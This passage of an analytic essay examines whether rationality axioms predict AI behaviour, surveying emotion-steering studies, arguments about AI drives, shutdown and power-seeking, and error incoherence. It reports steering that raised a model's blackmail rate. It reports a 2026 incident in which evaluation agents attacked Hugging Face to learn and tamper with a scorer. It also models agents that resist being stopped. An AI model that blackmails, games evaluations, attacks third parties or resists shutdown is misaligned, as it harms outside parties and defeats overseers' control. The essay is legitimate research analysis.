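One-off gambles don't show whether anger interferes with learning from mistakes. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 a card but make money overall. The player has to learn this by drawing cards.

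To induce anger, the researchers had the model write a short scene that would make someone angry, without naming the emotion. They then inserted the scene into the conversation as the model's own experience. This avoids telling the model to act angry, although it could still recognise the emotion and act it out. They tested four open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, in three types of agent. The simplest received a record of past results before each draw, and the most elaborate also kept short notes on what it had learned.

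In the simplest agent, anger reduced the number of decks that two Qwen models tried in the first ten rounds by about 0.85 standard deviations, but tended to increase it for GPT-oss-20B and Llama 3.1 8B. Anger also made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier (p = 0.0003). With twelve combinations of model and agent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will reach p < 0.05 by luck, but luck is a poor explanation for a p-value this small.

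These changes did not reliably lead to worse decisions. In rounds 21 to 40, anger did not significantly affect how often the model drew from the good decks in any of the twelve combinations, and long-run results were also much the same. With only 18 runs in each condition, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Ho and colleagues also report that anger made models less likely to change course after a bad start, but this effect was statistically significant only for GPT-oss-20B.

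Trying fewer decks doesn't violate an axiom of expected-utility theory. Exploring costs money now and provides information that is useful later, so an agent that cares less about the future should explore less. Loewenstein's claim that strong feelings make people care less about the future would fit the two Qwen models, which explored less, but not the models that explored more. Because the effect of anger changes direction from one model to another, a tester has little basis for predicting its effect on a third.

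### Emotion representations inside models

The vectors in these experiments are evidence that models represent emotions internally. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could reliably distinguish between emotions using a model's activations. This shows that the activations contain information about emotions, but not that the model uses it. To show that a representation affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes.

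According to Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Anthropic identified 171 emotion vectors in Claude. Strengthening the desperation vector raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and strengthening the calm vector reduced it to zero. Blackmail takes some planning, so the increase looks more like a change in what the model was willing to do than like the ineffectual behaviour that Loewenstein associates with uncontrolled anger. But the rates alone don't show whether the model's preferences remained consistent.

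Jeong extended the method to nine small open models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. An independent classifier detected the intended change of emotion in 37 of 40 comparisons. The experiments covered the tone of the text, not choices between options, and Jeong does not claim that the models feel anything.

They also showed that steering at higher strengths made some models repeat themselves or produce nonsense. If an anger vector makes a model less consistent, the cause might therefore not be anger, since any large enough change could have the same effect. Testers can check for this by adding an unrelated vector of the same size, or by measuring an ability that the emotion should not affect. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) used the second method on a model that reads images. On average, emotion vectors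 changed the emotion it identified in 47% of the pictures, but changed the gender it identified in only 2%.

Even a specific effect may not be due to what we would call anger. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to set levels of welfare assistance, the anger vector made it more generous, whereas angry people usually give less. They suggest that the vector may mix anger at a person with outrage at injustice. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) steered risk-taking and altruism in a Llama model directly, without steering any emotion. An anger vector that overlapped with a risk-taking vector could therefore make a model gamble for reasons unrelated to anger.

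A model's tone also doesn't reliably show which representations are active. Jeong reports Anthropic's finding that Claude could appear composed while the desperation vector was highly active. Hostile text may also have a cause other than an emotion representation. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh could have come from an active representation of anger, or from the model following the instruction "Don't stand down" in the file that set its personality. To tell which, an investigator would have to run the same model on the same inputs, record its activations, and see whether suppressing the anger vector changed what it wrote.

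## What a verdict of rationality allows one to predict about an AI system

Suppose a developer has tested an AI agent thoroughly, found that its choices satisfy all four axioms, and wants to know what it will do when nobody is watching. Omohundro (2007) gave an influential answer in *The Basic AI Drives*, long before current language models. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

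Omohundro argues that a system that pursues goals has a reason to model its own workings and improve itself. As it improves, he expects it to clarify its goals, express them as a utility function, and try to choose as a rational economic agent would. It will then protect that function from modification, because a later version with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. It will also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He allows that some exceptional systems will want to modify their own utility functions.

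His opening example is a chess-playing robot whose goal is to win games. It can win more of them with extra computing power, and it can't win any once someone has switched it off. He predicts that without special precautions it will break into other machines, copy itself and resist attempts to turn it off.

A robot could satisfy all four axioms and do none of this. The prediction also depends on premises about what the robot wants and what it can do:

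- Its utility depends on states of the world, such as how many games it has won. A robot that wants only to play by the book for as long as it is running loses nothing when someone switches it off.
- Its goal is the same in every situation. A robot that wants to win during a game, but wants nothing between games, has no reason to defend itself once the game is over.
- It cares about the future. Suppose it expects to win every game, and values each win at d times the one before. All its future wins are then worth d/(1 − d) present ones. If resisting a shutdown costs as much as two present wins, it should resist when d is 0.9, because its future wins are worth 9, but not when d is 0.5, because they are worth only 1.
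- It can act on its goal. It has to know that people might switch it off and have some way of stopping them. A program that can only output chess moves has no such option.

### Two agents and a stop instruction

The premise about states of the world matters a great deal when someone tells an agent to stop. Suppose one agent values finished tasks, and expects a utility of 10 if it ignores the instruction and 4 if it obeys. Another values only obeying instructions, and expects a utility of 1 if it obeys and 0 if it doesn't. Both rank their options by expected utility and satisfy every axiom, but only the second agent stops. A developer who knew only that both were rational couldn't predict which one would stop.

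Watching them stop once wouldn't settle the question either. The agent that values finished tasks might think that if it carries on, someone will notice and undo all its work, leaving it with 0. If the probability of this is q, ignoring the instruction is worth 10(1 − q), which is less than 4 when q is above 0.6. The agent therefore obeys only when it expects close supervision.

Most developers would probably want an agent whose utility depends on both finishing tasks and obeying instructions. Suppose it values finished tasks as before but gets 5 more utility if it obeys. It still ignores the instruction here, because continuing gives it 10 and stopping gives it only 4 + 5. But it obeys whenever stopping reduces its utility from tasks by less than 5. A tester who tried it only on short tasks could see it obey every time and later find that it wouldn't stop in the middle of a long one.

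Even the obedient agent would refuse to stop if it valued the number of instructions it obeyed and could obey many more by continuing. The robot that scored a point for each matching action likewise ignored its off button.

### Whether most goals lead to power

Someone who accepts all this can reply that we don't need to know an agent's goal if the same means are useful for nearly every goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed Omohundro's argument, called such means convergent. The usual examples are survival, money and computing power, which later writers often group under the term "power".

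Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Predicting a catastrophe requires a much stronger claim, that many agents would seek power even if doing so would permanently disempower humanity.

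Gallow similarly argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that useful resources are not always worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. If an AI agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would only delay the delivery.

To find out what rationality alone implies, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other, so we can only ask which act the agent is more likely to choose. Gallow finds that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. This bias means only that, with n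 options, the agent's probability of picking such an act is above 1/n. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He also considers agents with random goals, and he explicitly assumes that they maximise expected utility, that their utilities depend on final outcomes, and that they are certain those utilities won't change. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

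Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, and the stronger one lets it bring about everything the weaker one does, plus some further lotteries. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the stronger position. If that position expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. It will even risk failure to get there. For example, if the weaker position is worth 0.4 to it, the stronger one 0.5 and failure 0, it should take any gamble on the stronger position with less than a 20% chance of failure.

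Real choices rarely have this structure, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will tend to choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other position, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

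Suppose an easily pleased agent gives three of the four outcomes a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0. It prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which guarantees it a utility of 1, rather than promote a good one, which gives it an expected utility of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. It prefers to promote its favourite, for an expected utility of 1/2, rather than rule out a bad outcome, for 1/3. Which position gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals, although the argument was supposed to work without relying on them.

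Gallow and Tarsney seem to disagree about survival. Tarsney counts it as an increase in power because an agent that survives could usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. He admits this is an idealisation. An agent that has to fight off its operators to survive gives up whatever it could have had by cooperating, so the comparison no longer holds.

Power-seeking becomes easier to predict as the available power approaches the ability to bring about any outcome. Almost every maximiser would want that ability, unless seeking it meant giving up a great deal or the agent already expected to do very well. In a world with many powerful competitors, where no agent can expect that much power, Tarsney thinks that the usefulness of power may predict relatively little. He adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent system seeking power would be worrying enough. But none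 of this shows that real AI systems have anything like random goals. Gallow points out that a system trained for a task may be more likely to have that task as its goal than any other particular goal.

### Pressure towards consistent goals

A system could also become more goal-directed over time. Shah's construction showed that any behaviour fits some utility function, but Katja Grace argues in her AI Impacts essay that this matters less than it seems. A developer wants to know which behaviour is probable, and consistency can make some behaviours more likely than others without ruling any out.

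Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to an upgrade with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a worse deal than the original. If the assistant really wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep his money, but weighs the two differently at each step, it has a reason to change. This is true even though an observer could make its choices consistent by supposing that it enjoys talking to the salesperson.

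The change could come from the assistant itself, from developers who don't like the bill, or from competition with assistants that waste less. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), for the assistant to correct itself, it would have to notice the inconsistency and risk losing enough to make the problem a priority. It would also have to treat the loss as a reason to change, instead of concluding that losing money must be good because each step was good. Finally, it would have to be able to change its own preferences. An assistant that can't modify its own network would have to rely on its developers to do that.

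Grace also argues that the correction would probably leave the assistant with an ordinary goal. If an agent treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of red and blue balls. It would then pursue much the same things with less waste. This is plausible, but Grace presents it as a guess, and she doesn't know how strong the pressure to become consistent is. It hasn't stopped people from giving inconsistent answers to Allais's choices.

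In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the AI Impacts essay, Shah replied that Grace had started with an agent that already cared about something, whereas he was objecting to people who argued that a superintelligent system must care about something because it is rational. Grace then distinguished weak goals, where a system is drawn towards some outcomes at least sometimes, from strong goals, which it pursues consistently and effectively. They largely agreed that pressure towards consistency could turn weak goals into strong ones, and that the strength of this pressure was unknown. This leaves open whether an intelligent system needs even weak goals.

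Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected instead that nobody had explained what it would mean for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser of expected utility. If we infer its preferences from its behaviour, Shah's construction applies again. If we mean something inside the agent, we have to say what. Grace suggested a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but that is still a description of behaviour.

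Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a computer game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about games in which having more points is always better. Real people can also die from too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a points system would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said that a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would lose sight of cells and tissues. He thought that people who design AI systems in terms of utilities make the same mistake.

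Kokotajlo's reply is a good defence of using utilities to predict the kinds of choices we have already measured. We didn't need to know how the insulted man's brain produced his preferences to predict whether he would file a complaint. Ngo's objection is more serious for Omohundro's argument, which predicts how a system will behave in situations nobody has yet observed. To trust those predictions, we need some reason to think that whatever produced the measured choices will keep producing similar ones.

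### What training selects for

Training might provide that reason. Developers reward AI systems for good results, and a system that pursued those results consistently would presumably earn more reward than one that didn't. Tarsney considers the argument that optimisation will remove any system that isn't an expected-utility maximiser, because such a system suffers sure losses, but he is sceptical of it.

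Training can only remove faults that lower reward during training. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each episode in which it does what the user asked, and the user tells it to stop halfway in one episode out of a thousand. An agent that values only finished tasks earns 0.999 per episode on average, while an agent that values obedience earns 1. Training barely distinguishes between them, although they behave in opposite ways when told to stop.

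Some small agents have learned the wrong goal during training. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This counts against the idea that training produces systems that maximise whatever their developers rewarded. But the agent does seem to have pursued keys, so the example is no evidence that training fails to produce goals.

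Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that we shouldn't expect an AI system to act as any kind of optimiser unless developers put considerable effort into making it one. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next as the model generates text or takes actions. Among all such systems, those that optimise one fixed objective have measure zero, so a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one of them.

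Even if very few possible programs optimise an objective, training could still produce one. Programs that add correctly are also a tiny share of all possible programs, but engineers produce them easily because they don't pick programs at random. A system could also be dangerous if it only came close to optimising an objective. The important question is how close training brings real models, and answering it requires experiments.

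### How models fail

Hägele and colleagues ran such experiments on models' errors. They gave a model the same task many times, and separated the error into bias (how far its average result is from the right one) and variance (how much its results differ from run to run):

error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. If a model consistently pursued the wrong goal, a large share of its error should come from bias rather than variance.

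For coding tasks, error was measured by which tests a model's program passed. Suppose two models each write programs that pass half the tests on average. If one model's programs pass the same half on every run, all of its error is bias. If the other's pass each test on half of the runs, half of its error is variance.

A more capable model can have a higher error-incoherence than a weaker one. On a single test that a model passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is p. A model that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9 and one that passes 20% of the time scores 0.2, even though the better model's results vary less. A high score therefore describes only a model's failures and doesn't show that its behaviour is erratic overall.

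On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain it. The longer and shorter attempts were similarly accurate, so the odd consequence described above doesn't explain the difference in incoherence either.

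Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions but tended to make less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bigger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

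Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind the best current systems. The tasks also had clear right answers, so what the developers rewarded was close to what they wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that when developers reward something different from what they want, bias would come to dominate the errors as models improve.

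Variable results don't always mean variable goals. An agent that wants to fool a test might try a different trick on every run. Some tricks would work and others would fail, so its results would vary widely even though its goal never changed. The measure compares a model's results with a target the researchers chose, so it doesn't identify the model's own goal.

A more direct way to measure goal-directedness is to change an agent's circumstances and see whether it still brings about the same result. For instance, we could block the usual route to finishing a task. An agent following a habit will get stuck, while one whose goal is to finish the task will look for another route. We would also have to check that the agent can take the other route when asked, because otherwise we could mistake an agent that lacks the skill for one that lacks the goal.

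### One attack and two possible goals

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to work separately. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automated scorer worked, although a more obvious explanation would be that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

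The agents already had a general way to produce the answers, but they worried that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them and disqualify any that had cheated. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports that the reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for shared infrastructure and login credentials. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read closely, and relied heavily on AI tools that METR says are often unreliable.

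The attack can be rational, in the expected-utility sense, for either goal. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to passing the evaluation and 0 to failing. It has the answer but thinks there is an 80% chance that the scorer will reject it, so submitting the answer has an expected utility of 0.2. If the attack has a 50% chance of revealing how to get the answer accepted, and the agent can still submit the answer if the attack fails, attacking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A second agent, with the same utilities, has no answer but is sure that the scorer would accept one. If the attack has a 50% chance of finding the answer, attacking has an expected utility of 0.5, and doing nothing has an expected utility of 0. Both agents therefore attack without violating an axiom.

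If someone gave both agents the answers, the one that lacked an answer would submit it and stop, while the one worried about the scorer would carry on. The real agents carried on when they could already produce the answers, which supports METR's judgement. If OpenAI had convinced the agents that the scorer checked only the answer, those worried about the scorer would have had no further reason to attack. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented the check they feared. Moving the answers somewhere safer would have deterred only agents looking for answers.

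The incident is also a reason not to rely too much on the prediction that advanced systems will fail incoherently. Hundreds of agents worked on shared projects over several days and achieved things none of them could have achieved alone. But a single incident doesn't show how often failures take this form.

It also weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He doubts that advanced systems would pursue a badly specified goal to catastrophic lengths, because language models already understand what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. A model can understand a limit without caring about it enough to respect it, and its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how much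 it cares. The attack was still far from the disempowerment of humanity that Thorstad was discussing.

Some of the agents ended their own runs to obtain information about the scorer for the others. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score or had a strong drive to protect itself. It would make sense for an agent that gave some weight to the others' success, especially if it thought its own attempt was already lost. Suppose an agent saw a 2% chance of passing and thought that ending its run would lead, on average, to one more of the others passing. It would end its run if it valued another agent's success at more than a fiftieth of its own. For the same expected benefit to the others, an agent with a 90% chance of passing would need to value their success almost as much as its own. To predict which agents would volunteer, we would therefore have to know both how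 much they cared about the others and how they rated their own chances.
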